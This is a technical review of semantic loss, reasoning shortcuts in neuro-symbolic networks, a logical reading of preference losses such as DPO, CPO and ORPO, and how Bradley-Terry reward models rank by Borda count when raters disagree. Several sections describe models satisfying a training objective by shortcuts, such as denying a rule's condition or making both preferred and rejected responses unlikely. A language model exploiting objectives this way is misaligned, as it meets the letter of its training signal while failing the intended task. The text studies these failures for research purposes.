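Semantic loss was first tested on semi-supervised learning, where only a few of the training examples have labels. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, adding semantic loss for the exactly-one rule raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 percent with 100 labelled images. On a similar dataset of clothing pictures, accuracy rose from 69.5 to 86.7 percent. Ladder networks, a leading method of the time, scored 98.9 percent on the digits and 81.5 percent on the clothing. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3 percent on the digits, so most of the gain there probably came from pushing the network toward confident predictions. When every image had a label, semantic loss made almost no difference.

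Xu and colleagues also tried more complicated rules. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid, and the rule required its output to be a connected path between them. Semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7.0 to 69.9 percent, and the share that were correct from 5.6 to 28.5 percent. The proportion of valid paths that were correct therefore fell from about four in five to two in five, because the network had learned to satisfy the rule much better than it had learned the task.

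### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

In propositional logic, "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so it is true whenever P is false. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, show how this can defeat the purpose of a rule. They removed the labels from all the 6s in a set of handwritten digits and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise 6s, or by never calling an upside-down image a 9. They found that existing methods tend to produce the second behaviour.

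Some arithmetic shows why semantic loss would do so. Let $p$ be the probability the network gives to the upside-down image being a 9, and $q$ the probability it gives to the original being a 6. The rule fails with probability $p(1-q)$. If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.1, lowering $p$ by 0.01 makes failure 0.009 less likely, while raising $q$ by 0.01 makes it 0.006 less likely. Denying the condition, by lowering $p$, has the larger effect whenever $p+q$ is less than 1, as it usually will be for a network that has never seen a labelled 6. As $p$ falls, the benefit of raising $q$ shrinks towards zero.

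In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) ran this experiment with several methods. After training with semantic loss, the network never answered "9" for an upside-down 6, but it also recognised none of the 6s. Its accuracy on all ten digits was 76.1 percent, compared with 88.4 percent for a network trained without the rule.

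Li and colleagues' remedy gives "not P" and "Q" separate weights, which training adjusts to reflect how each image should satisfy the rule. They report 98.8 percent accuracy on the 6s. However, they prove that their loss is zero exactly when the rule holds, so a network that always predicts "not P" still has zero loss on the rule. The weights can only affect which optimal behaviour the network learns. When Takemura and Inoue tried this method, the network recognised no 6s, so its success seems to depend on the details of training.

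Takemura and Inoue's own method stores the rules as a matrix of zeros and ones, one row per rule, and uses it to calculate how badly the network's outputs break each rule. For the rule about 6s, this amount is $\max(0,p-q)$. The trained network recognised 92.3 percent of the 6s. When the researchers hid the labels of the 9s instead and reversed the rule, it recognised 65.6 percent of the 9s. On USPS, another collection of digits, the corresponding figures were only 42.4 and 19.4 percent.

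They attribute the improvement to a direct link between each output and a logical variable, which they say forces the outputs close to true or false. But the violation is also zero when $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5. A simpler explanation is that lowering $p$ and raising $q$ reduce $p-q$ by the same amount, so the loss does not favour denying the condition. Denying it still satisfies the loss, though, and the network that recognised most of the 6s avoided answering "9" for 77.7 percent of them when they were upside down.

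### Right answers from wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a network that recognises concepts with rules that derive an answer from them. A typical system reads two handwritten digits and adds them. The training data usually contain only the sums, because labelling every concept is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training set with just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 gets both sums right.

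This is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define one as a concept distribution $p_\theta(C\mid X)$ such that

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta)=\max_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'})\quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C\mid X)\not\equiv p^*(G\mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $C$ is the set of concepts the network outputs, and $G$ is the set of true concepts. $\mathcal{L}$ is the average log-probability of the correct answers in the training data. The network's concepts are wrong, but training for longer can't fix them because $\mathcal{L}$ is already at its maximum. Semantic loss has the same problem, since it is zero whenever the network is certain of concepts that lead to the right answer.

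The standard example is a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car will still stop at all the right times. Suppose the designers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are in the way. The network will report a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance will keep going.

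To count the shortcuts, consider every function $\alpha$ that turns the true concepts $g$ into reported ones. If $\beta$ is the answer that the rules give for a set of concepts, the number of optimal functions is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\left\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\right\}$$

A pedestrian and a red light can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. Three mean "stop", and an optimal network can classify each of these as any of the three. The fourth means "go", and the network must classify it correctly. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 optimal functions, of which 26 are shortcuts. This count includes only networks that assign all their probability to one combination for each input, but mixtures of these functions can be optimal too.

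The loss would be the same if the designers had called the variables A and B instead of "pedestrian" and "red light". Those names make the rule look unambiguous to a reader. As with rewards that favour the same behaviour, the training data can't determine which of the 27 functions the designers meant.

### Remedies

One remedy is to train on another task with different rules for the same concepts. Suppose the network is also trained on emergencies, in which the car must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights. A red light alone now requires stopping in only one task, while a pedestrian requires it in both, so the network can no longer confuse the two. Only 4 of the 27 functions remain. They differ in whether the network reports a red light when there is a pedestrian, which affects neither task.

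Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this by training networks on sums and products of digits. With semantic loss, the F1 score for the digits (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) was 0.0 after training on sums alone and 76.1 after training on products alone. Training on both raised it to 99.8. Finding a second task that separates the right concepts is the difficult part.

Another remedy is to have a second network reconstruct the input from the reported concepts. Two different situations then can't share a description, which reduces the 27 functions to 6. But the first network can still swap descriptions, so it may report every lone pedestrian as a lone red light and vice versa. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count the optimal functions for a task where the network receives three bits and must output whether the number of 1s is odd.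 Each answer fits four combinations of bits, so there are $4^4\times4^4=65{,}536$ optimal functions without reconstruction and $4!\times4!=576$ with it.

Labelling the concepts directly works better but costs more. If labels fix the meaning of $\nu_y$ of the $|S_y|$ combinations that lead to answer $y$, the number of optimal functions with reconstruction is

$$\prod_y\left(|S_y|-\nu_y\right)!$$

For the three bits, labelling two combinations for each answer leaves four functions, and labelling three for each answer leaves only the correct one. Without reconstruction, all eight combinations need labels. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations, which doubles with each added yes-or-no concept.

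A designer can also restrict the network. If the same small network reads each bit separately, it can't swap whole combinations. It could still read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, but flipping all three bits changes an odd count into an even one, so the answers would be wrong and only the correct reading remains. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, every network without this restriction learned a shortcut on this task, and no network with it did. For sums of digits, the restriction reduced the share of networks with shortcuts from 83 percent to zero among those trained with semantic loss.

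Those training sets contained every possible combination. In another test, the researchers used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even digits or two odd ones. A network trained with semantic loss still scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Adding reconstruction did not improve the digit score. Adding concept labels raised it to 21.5, and adding both raised it to 61.5.

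The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog, a system that enforces its rules strictly, scored 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A developer who judged the system by its action score would have preferred the version with the worse concepts. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues still lists finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling as an open problem.

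### Searching for shortcuts before training

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) look for shortcuts without training a network. They treat the meaning of each network output as an unknown and the rules as constraints, then have a program search for solutions other than the intended one.

Suppose four symbols stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and the only constraints are that the first and last add up to 3 and so do the middle two. If every symbol must have a different meaning, there are 8 solutions, 7 of them shortcuts. Giving the network the second symbol's meaning, 1, also fixes the third, which leaves 2 solutions. The paper's introduction gives 4, but its worked example has the correct count of 2. Fixing the first symbol as well leaves only the intended solution.

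One quick test for shortcuts is to swap the meanings of two symbols and check whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that, at least when every symbol has a different meaning, a set of constraints can be free of shortcuts only if every such swap breaks a constraint. However, a set that meets this condition can still allow shortcuts. Suppose three symbols mean 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a constraint, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 are also solutions, because shifting all three meanings by the same amount preserves the order.

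They also prove that deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Their program still took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. It stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts, a limit it reached on BDD-OIA. They represented that task with only a few synthetic examples, so the full training set may rule out many of these shortcuts.

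When the program finds a shortcut, it can add a constraint that fixes the meaning of one concept, then search again. For BDD-OIA it had to do this 21 times, once for every concept, which amounts to defining all of them by hand. On a similar driving task, also with 21 concepts, it still hadn't removed all the shortcuts after 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues link this to their proof that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. But each round should fix a new concept, so 21 rounds should be enough. The failure probably comes from the implementation.

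Removing every shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network learns the right concepts. In one of Takemura and Inoue's experiments, the training sums were 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Besides the correct reading, these sums allow two others, in which the digits 2, 3 and 4 are read as 3, 2 and 3 or as 4, 1 and 2. The matrix method recognised 41.1 percent of the digits, about what a network would score if it read the 0s and 1s correctly and got everything else wrong.

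Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, but accuracy rose to only 68.3 percent. It reached 99.5 percent after the researchers also added 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, which rule out nothing further. With semantic loss, accuracy stayed at 19.1 percent after the first sum was added and reached only 27.1 percent after all three. Takemura and Inoue say such methods have difficulty escaping their initial shortcuts. But no shortcuts were left after the first sum was added, so the remaining errors must come from training that failed to reach the optimum.

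## Translating preference losses back into logic

Semantic loss turns a rule into a loss, but most losses that developers use to train language models on human preferences did not start out as rules. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) asks whether one can start from an existing loss and find a logical formula that compiles back into exactly that loss. The paper calls this decompilation.

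Direct preference alignment trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one pair from a safety dataset, the prompt asks whether drinking brake fluid will kill you. The rejected response just answers no, while the preferred response adds that drinking it can be extremely dangerous and cause vomiting, fainting and kidney damage. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Its many variants have equations that differ by a term or two, so it is hard to tell whether they favour different behaviour.

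### From equation to formula

Most of these losses have the form

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{T}{B}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $T$ and $B$ are expressions built from the probabilities that the model gives to the winner and the loser. The loss falls as $T/B$ grows. With $\beta=1$ it equals $-\log\frac{T}{T+B}$.

Richardson and colleagues translate $T$ and $B$ separately. They turn each of the model's predictions into a proposition. $W$ means "the winner is a valid response" and has the probability $P_w$ that the model gives to the winner. $L$ and $P_l$ are the same for the loser. The rest of the translation follows three rules:

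- One minus a probability becomes "not".
- A product becomes "and".
- A sum becomes "or", provided its terms can't be true together.

These rules reverse weighted model counting, the calculation behind semantic loss, so the probability of the resulting formula is the original expression.

Take ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which compares the odds of the two responses. The odds of a response with probability $P$ are $P/(1-P)$, so the ratio is

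$$\frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}=\frac{P_w(1-P_l)}{P_l(1-P_w)}$$

The numerator becomes $W\land\neg L$ and the denominator becomes $L\land\neg W$. ORPO therefore compares the probability that only the winner is valid with the probability that only the loser is. If the model gives the winner a probability of 0.5 and the loser 0.2, these probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the loss with $\beta=1$ is $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22.

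### Why one formula is not enough

An ordinary semantic loss comes from a single formula $F$. It can take the same form as the preference losses, but only if $T$ and $B$ are the probabilities of $F$ and its negation. Cross-entropy, which simply raises the winner's probability, meets this condition with $F=W$, $T=P_w$ and $B=1-P_w$. ORPO does not, because "only the winner is valid" and "only the loser is valid" are not each other's negations.

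CPO (contrastive preference optimization) has an even simpler ratio, $P_w/P_l$. Richardson and colleagues checked all 16 truth functions of $W$ and $L$ and found that none of them compiles into this loss. If a formula did, its probability would depend only on the ratio, so halving both $P_w$ and $P_l$ would leave it unchanged. With $P_w=0.5$ and $P_l=0.2$, for example, it would stay at 0.71 however many times we halved them. But repeated halving makes both propositions almost certainly false, so the probability of any formula approaches 0 or 1.

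One could encode any ratio by adding extra propositions with suitable weights, but much of the meaning would then be hidden in the weights. Richardson and colleagues keep the original propositions and use a more flexible object, a preference structure, which has three parts:

- a core formula $P$
- a conditioning constraint $P_C$, which selects the cases that count
- an additive constraint $P_A$, which selects the cases that count on both sides of the ratio

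The formulas for the top and bottom are then

$$F_T=(P\lor P_A)\land P_C,\qquad F_B=(\neg P\lor P_A)\land P_C$$

Any two formulas can be written this way, by setting $P$ to $F_B\to F_T$, $P_C$ to $F_T\lor F_B$ and $P_A$ to $F_T\land F_B$.

For ORPO, this gives the core formula $(L\land\neg W)\to(W\land\neg L)$. The two sides of the arrow can't both be true, so the implication holds exactly when $L\land\neg W$ is false. It is therefore equivalent to $L\to W$, which means that if the loser is valid, the winner is valid too. The conditioning constraint becomes "exactly one of them is valid". The additive constraint is "false", since no case satisfies both $L\land\neg W$ and $W\land\neg L$.

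For CPO, the top is $W$ and the bottom is $L$, so the core formula is $L\to W$ again. The conditioning constraint is "at least one of them is valid" and the additive constraint is "both are valid". (For cross-entropy, the paper lists a conditioning constraint of "false", which would exclude every case. The construction gives "true".)

### The cases that count

CPO and ORPO have the same core formula but count different cases. In the table below, the model again gives the winner 0.5 and the loser 0.2. The last column is unCPO, the ordinary semantic loss of $L\to W$, which Richardson and colleagues made by compiling the formula without any constraints.

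| Valid responses | Probability | CPO | ORPO | unCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 | for and against | – | for |
| Winner only | 0.4 | for | for | for |
| Loser only | 0.1 | against | against | against |
| Neither | 0.4 | – | – | for |
| **Total for / against** | | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| **Loss** | | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

A conditioning constraint makes the loss ignore the cases that violate it, but the model doesn't have to satisfy it. This is easy to misread, and Richardson and colleagues themselves describe CPO's constraint as requiring that the winner or the loser be valid. If the model lowered the winner's probability to 0.01 and the loser's to 0.001, CPO's loss would fall from 0.34 to 0.10, even though the probability that neither response is valid would then be 99 percent.

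The shared core formula also results partly from the construction. In both losses, "winner only" counts purely in favour and "loser only" purely against, so the core formula must be true in the first case and false in the second. Its value in the other two cases makes no difference, because the constraints override it. "The winner is valid", "the loser is not valid" and "only the winner is valid" would therefore compile into the same losses as "if the loser is valid, so is the winner". The table is a firmer result than the implication, which is only one of four formulas that summarise it.

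How much CPO and ORPO differ depends on what one uses as the probability of a response. A 100-token response whose tokens have an average probability of 0.5 (as a geometric mean) has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$. At that scale $1-P$ is practically 1, so the two ratios are almost identical. The original ORPO avoids this through length normalisation, which uses the average of 0.5 instead of the total, while the original CPO uses the total. Richardson and colleagues leave length normalisation out of the formulas, although the two losses are nearly the same without it.

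### DPO and its reference model

DPO also uses the probabilities that a frozen reference model gives to the two responses. Its ratio is

$$\frac{P_w\,P_l^{\mathrm{ref}}}{P_l\,P_w^{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

With $W_r$ and $L_r$ for validity under the reference model, the top becomes $W\land L_r$ and the bottom becomes $L\land W_r$. The core formula is $(W_r\land L)\to(L_r\land W)$, which is equivalent to two simpler implications:

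- $(W_r\land L)\to W$. If the winner is valid under the reference model and the loser is valid under the trained model, then the winner is valid under the trained model.
- $(W_r\land\neg L_r)\to\neg L$. If only the winner is valid under the reference model, then the loser is not valid under the trained model.

Richardson and colleagues think these make sense, but find the conditioning constraint hard to justify from first principles. The four propositions have 16 combinations, of which only 7 count:

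| Valid under the reference model | Valid under the trained model | How DPO counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | Loser only | against |
| Winner only | Both | against |
| Loser only | Winner only | for |
| Loser only | Both | for |
| Both | Winner only | for |
| Both | Loser only | against |
| Both | Both | for and against |

DPO ignores the case where only the winner is valid under both models, which looks like the ideal outcome. It also ignores the case where neither response is valid under the reference model and only the winner is valid under the trained one, which is a clear improvement. DPO measures change from the reference model, which could explain why it ignores the first case, where nothing has changed, but not the second. The constraint comes from the algebra of the ratio, and someone starting from a description of good behaviour would have no obvious reason to choose it.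 As with CPO, the core formula is not unique. Its value doesn't matter in the 9 ignored cases or the one that counts on both sides, so $2^{10}=1{,}024$ core formulas would give the same loss.

Training can't change the reference model, so its two probabilities act as a fixed offset for each pair. Suppose the reference model gives the winner 0.1 and the loser 0.4, and training raises the winner to 0.2 without changing the loser. The ratio rises from 1 to 2 and the loss with $\beta=1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.41, but the loser is still twice as likely as the winner. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proves that DPO can fail in this way when the RLHF-optimal policy doesn't make the winner more likely than the loser. DPO then optimises the advantage over the reference model instead of agreement with people's preferences.

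SimPO (simple preference optimization) has no reference model but requires the winner to beat the loser by a margin $\gamma$. Its ratio is $P_w/(P_l\,e^{\gamma})$. Richardson and colleagues give it the same formula as DPO by inventing a reference model that makes every winner $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely as its loser. No such model exists if response A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, because the first two pairs make A $e^{2\gamma}$ times as likely as C, while the third makes it $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely. The method therefore assumes that the data contain no such triples and no cycles.

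Adding a reference model to other losses produces new losses. When Richardson and colleagues add one to ORPO, the core formula simplifies to the first of DPO's two implications. They do not test the resulting loss.

### How many losses there are, and how they are ordered

With $n$ propositions, a truth table has $2^n$ rows. A loss can count each row for, against, both or neither, so there are

$$4^{2^n}$$

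possible preference structures. That is 256 for the two propositions in CPO and ORPO and about 4.3 billion for the four in DPO. Richardson and colleagues call this an upper bound, since many structures are useless. Some count nothing on one side, and others have identical formulas on both sides and so a constant ratio of 1. Of the 256 structures with two propositions, 46 are useless in one of these ways. The other 210 form pairs that differ only in having the top and bottom swapped, so each member of a pair favours what the other discourages.

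Logical entailment gives the remaining losses a partial order. Structure A entails structure B if A's top formula implies B's top formula and B's bottom formula implies A's bottom formula. In the truth table, one can then get from A's stricter loss to B's looser one by adding "for" marks and removing "against" marks. Richardson and colleagues prove that when A entails B, A's loss is at least as high as B's for every model and dataset.

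Both CPO and ORPO are stricter than unCPO, as the losses in the example suggest (0.34 for CPO, 0.22 for ORPO and 0.11 for unCPO). CPO and ORPO cannot be ranked against each other by strictness. CPO's loss is higher in the example, but if we swap the two probabilities, so that the winner has 0.2 and the loser 0.5, ORPO's loss is higher, at 1.61 compared with 1.25 for CPO.

The strictest loss in the paper, CEUnl, counts "winner only" in favour and everything else against. All the losses from CEUnl to unCPO treat "winner only" and "loser only" the same way. They differ only in how they treat "both" and "neither", with four options for each, which makes 16 losses including the two endpoints. Four of the 16 were already known: CEUnl, cross-entropy, CPO and ORPO. For losses without a reference model, this is probably the method's most useful result, because it reduces a confusing set of equations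 to two questions about how to treat a pair of valid responses and a pair of invalid ones.

The order does not rank losses by quality, because a loss that is higher for every model may still have its minimum in the same place. For example, adding 10 to a loss raises it for every model but does not change which model minimizes it.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary language-model training. If "this token is a valid continuation" is a proposition, then the likelihood of an $n$-token text is the probability that all $n$ propositions are true. Only one of the $2^n$ possible cases satisfies this formula, so no satisfiable formula can be stricter. Richardson and colleagues suggest that this strictness may help explain why next-token prediction trains models so effectively. As support, they show that the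 gradient of a semantic loss contains a factor of $2^{I}$, where $I$ measures the formula's strictness in bits, but the gradient also contains a factor of $2^{-I}$, which cancels the first and leaves the usual gradient of a negative logarithm. They note that a stricter formula need not give better updates, and they did not train any models with these losses at scale.

### Testing new losses

Richardson and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, on about 60,000 preference pairs with CPO and with four of the new losses. They generated responses to the prompts in a test set of about 2,000 examples and scored the responses with an existing reward model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the response from the model trained with the new loss scored at least as high as the response from the model trained with CPO.

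| Loss | Both valid | Neither valid | Win rate against CPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cCPO | for | – | 52.0 |
| qfUNL | – | for and against | 48.9 |
| cfUNL | – | for | 46.1 |
| unCPO | for | for | 46.0 |

The two losses with the lowest win rates are the ones that count "neither valid" purely in favour. Richardson and colleagues had expected these to do badly because a model can satisfy them by making both responses invalid, which they call an unintentional alignment shortcut. In a separate run meant to bring out extreme behaviour, cfUNL and unCPO pushed the probabilities of both responses towards zero. Another loss kept both probabilities high. The paper calls this loss cfUNL too, but presumably means cCPO, which counts "both valid" in favour.

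The truth table predicts part of this. As with the rule about upside-down digits, making the condition false is the easier way to satisfy unCPO's formula while both probabilities are low, so training tends to lower $P_l$. But the table doesn't explain why the winner's probability also fell. Both losses can be low when the winner is unlikely, but for any given $P_l$ they fall as $P_w$ rises. A plausible cause is that the two responses to a prompt often share a lot of text, so an update that makes one less likely also affects the other.

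The win rates are weak evidence for cCPO. Ties count as wins for the new loss, so a model trained with it would score above 50 percent against an equally good model if there were any ties. The reported variation comes from generating responses three times without repeating the training. The researchers also used the same reward model to choose the training settings and to judge the results. They describe the study as a small test of feasibility.

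They also found that the win rate of qfUNL varied with the type of prompt, from 34.7 percent on one subset of the data to 57.9 percent on another. They conjecture that different kinds of preference data need different formulas. This could be true, but the experiment used one small model, and the lower figure had a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

### What the formulas leave out

The formula for a loss describes the ratio $T/B$, but not the function applied to it. IPO, another variant of DPO, has the same preference structure as DPO and replaces the logarithmic loss with

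$$\left(\log\frac{T}{B}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, IPO's loss is lowest when the log-ratio is 5, which is a ratio of about 148. DPO's loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so a ratio of 1,000 has a lower loss than 148 under DPO but a higher one under IPO. The two losses translate to the same logical formula but have different optimal policies, so the formula alone is not the full specification that a loss encodes.

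The translation may also cover only part of a loss. As originally proposed, CPO and ORPO both add a cross-entropy term that raises the winner's probability, but Richardson and colleagues leave this term out. Without it, the CPO loss stays the same when the winner's and loser's probabilities fall by the same factor, whereas the full loss increases.

Some losses don't fit the translation rules. DPOP, a variant designed to stop the winner's probability from falling below the reference model's, contains the square of $P_w$. Translating $P_w\times P_w$ gives "$W$ and $W$", which is equivalent to $W$ and so has probability $P_w$ instead of $P_w^2$. Richardson and colleagues get around this by treating the two factors as separate propositions that happen to have the same probability. This reproduces the loss, but the formula now contains two independent copies of a single prediction.

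The formula for a preference loss doesn't specify what people preferred. It is the same for every pair, whether the prompt is about brake fluid or poetry. The reason the longer of two answers about brake fluid is better appears only in the labels, so a developer who wants to know which qualities the loss rewards has to study the data.

The formula also does not determine what a model learns. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that most leading preference-tuned models gave the winner a higher probability than the loser on fewer than 60 percent of the pairs in common datasets, even though all the losses here count "winner only" in favour.

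### Are these really probabilities of being valid?

The translation is algebraically exact, but its meaning depends on reading $P_w$ as the probability that the winner is valid. Richardson and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that a response is valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability, and none of their results depend on this. Such a threshold would make validity deterministic. With a threshold of 0.1, responses with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 are both certainly valid, so the chance that only the winner is valid is zero, not 40 percent.

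The calculation also assumes that $W$ and $L$ are independent. If the loser were valid only when the winner was, the probability of "loser only" would be 0 instead of 0.1, and ORPO's loss would be 0 instead of 0.22. Two answers to the same question are unlikely to be independent, so it is hard to interpret the loss as the probability that some statement about the model is true.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues take up the first of these problems. They note that a language model divides its probability among competing words, so an acceptable word can have a low probability because many other words are also acceptable. This matters more for measuring a model's knowledge than for training, where the probabilities only have to provide a useful signal. They correct for it by multiplying a word's odds by roughly the number of plausible alternatives. In one example, a small model gives "airplane"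 a probability of 0.0055 as something a computer is not, and 0.00003 as something a computer is. With about 53 and 61 plausible alternatives, the adjusted probabilities are 0.23 and 0.002. (The paper gives 0.58 and 0.001, which don't follow from its formula.) They still treat the propositions as independent, and list this as a limitation.

They used the adjusted probabilities to test 12 models on implications such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, then it is a mammal". A model passed a test if the implication's probability exceeded 0.75, its value when every proposition has probability 0.5. Larger models did worse. The smallest Gemma model from Google passed 79.7 percent of the tests, and the largest passed 45.2 percent. From the smallest to the largest, the average adjusted probability of the narrower category rose from 0.53 to 0.70, while that of the broader category fell from 0.70 to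 0.45. At these averages, the implication holds with probability 0.84 for the smallest model and 0.62 for the largest.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. A simpler explanation is that a larger model has learned that people usually call a golden retriever a dog. "Mammal" then becomes less likely as the next word, though it is just as true, and the adjustment doesn't fully correct for this. Preference losses use the same kind of probability, so it is safer to read "valid" in the formula for CPO or DPO as "likely to be written" than as "acceptable".

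## The reward implied by a preference loss

The labels in a preference dataset usually come from many people who disagree, but a preference loss fits a single reward to all their choices.

Suppose 60 percent of a company's users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a 60 percent chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. A reward model trained with this loss will therefore score A 0.41 higher than B, even though the users value A at 0.6 on average and B at 4.

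### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

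Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a random rater prefers $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$. In the example, A has a Borda count of 0.55 and B has 0.45.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in one option's score $\hat u(a)$ makes no difference, so the derivative is zero. This gives, for every option $a$,

$$\sum_{b}\sigma\left(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\right)=\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

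The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $a$, and the right side is $|\mathcal{A}|$ times the Borda count of $a$. Because the left side grows with $\hat u(a)$, an option with a higher Borda count also has a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a minimum exists, and this penalty doesn't change the order. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any option any score.

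Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and 40 percent value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. A has the highest average value and beats each of the others in 60 percent of comparisons. But everyone prefers B to C, so B has a Borda count of 0.63 and A has 0.57, and the reward model ranks B first. If the developers had left C out of the dataset, A would have come first. The majority could also put A first by claiming falsely to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 0.43. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, and the theorem extends this to raters who want to influence a reward model.

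The fitted ranking does match the ranking by average value if raters' departures from the average are independent of each other and follow the same distribution for every option. That assumption seems reasonable for random slips, but not for lasting disagreements. In general, no method can recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. If the 40 percent in the first example valued B at 1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but B's average would be 0.4, below A's.

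Mistakes would help here, as they do in inverse reinforcement learning. If each person chose according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own values, the 60 percent would pick A only 73 percent of the time, and the 40 percent would almost never pick it. A would win 44 percent of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly prefer B. But mistakes wouldn't be enough if the majority valued A at 3, because A would then win 57 percent of comparisons despite having an average value of only 1.8.

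Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to give this information a low score, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to the students who need the aid.

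### Modelling the disagreement

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible values instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean $\hat\mu$ and a standard deviation $\hat s$ for each response, with the loss

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\hat\mu_w-\hat\mu_l}{\sqrt{\hat s_w^2+\hat s_l^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a value drawn for the winner exceeds one drawn for the loser. Another version, the categorical one, spreads probability over a fixed list of values.

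In a first test, the options were the numbers from 0 to 1. All raters valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. For each option from 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average value was still its own number. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, which ranks 1, the best option on average, level with 0.45. The distributional models correctly showed high variance for the options above 0.8.

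The researchers then used a set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The hidden context was which standard the raters used for each pair. The researchers checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. "Cautious" means they scored each response by the lowest 1 percent of its distribution.

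| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

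The distributional models could also be used to detect that information was missing from the data. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses explained 89 percent of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two datasets combined.

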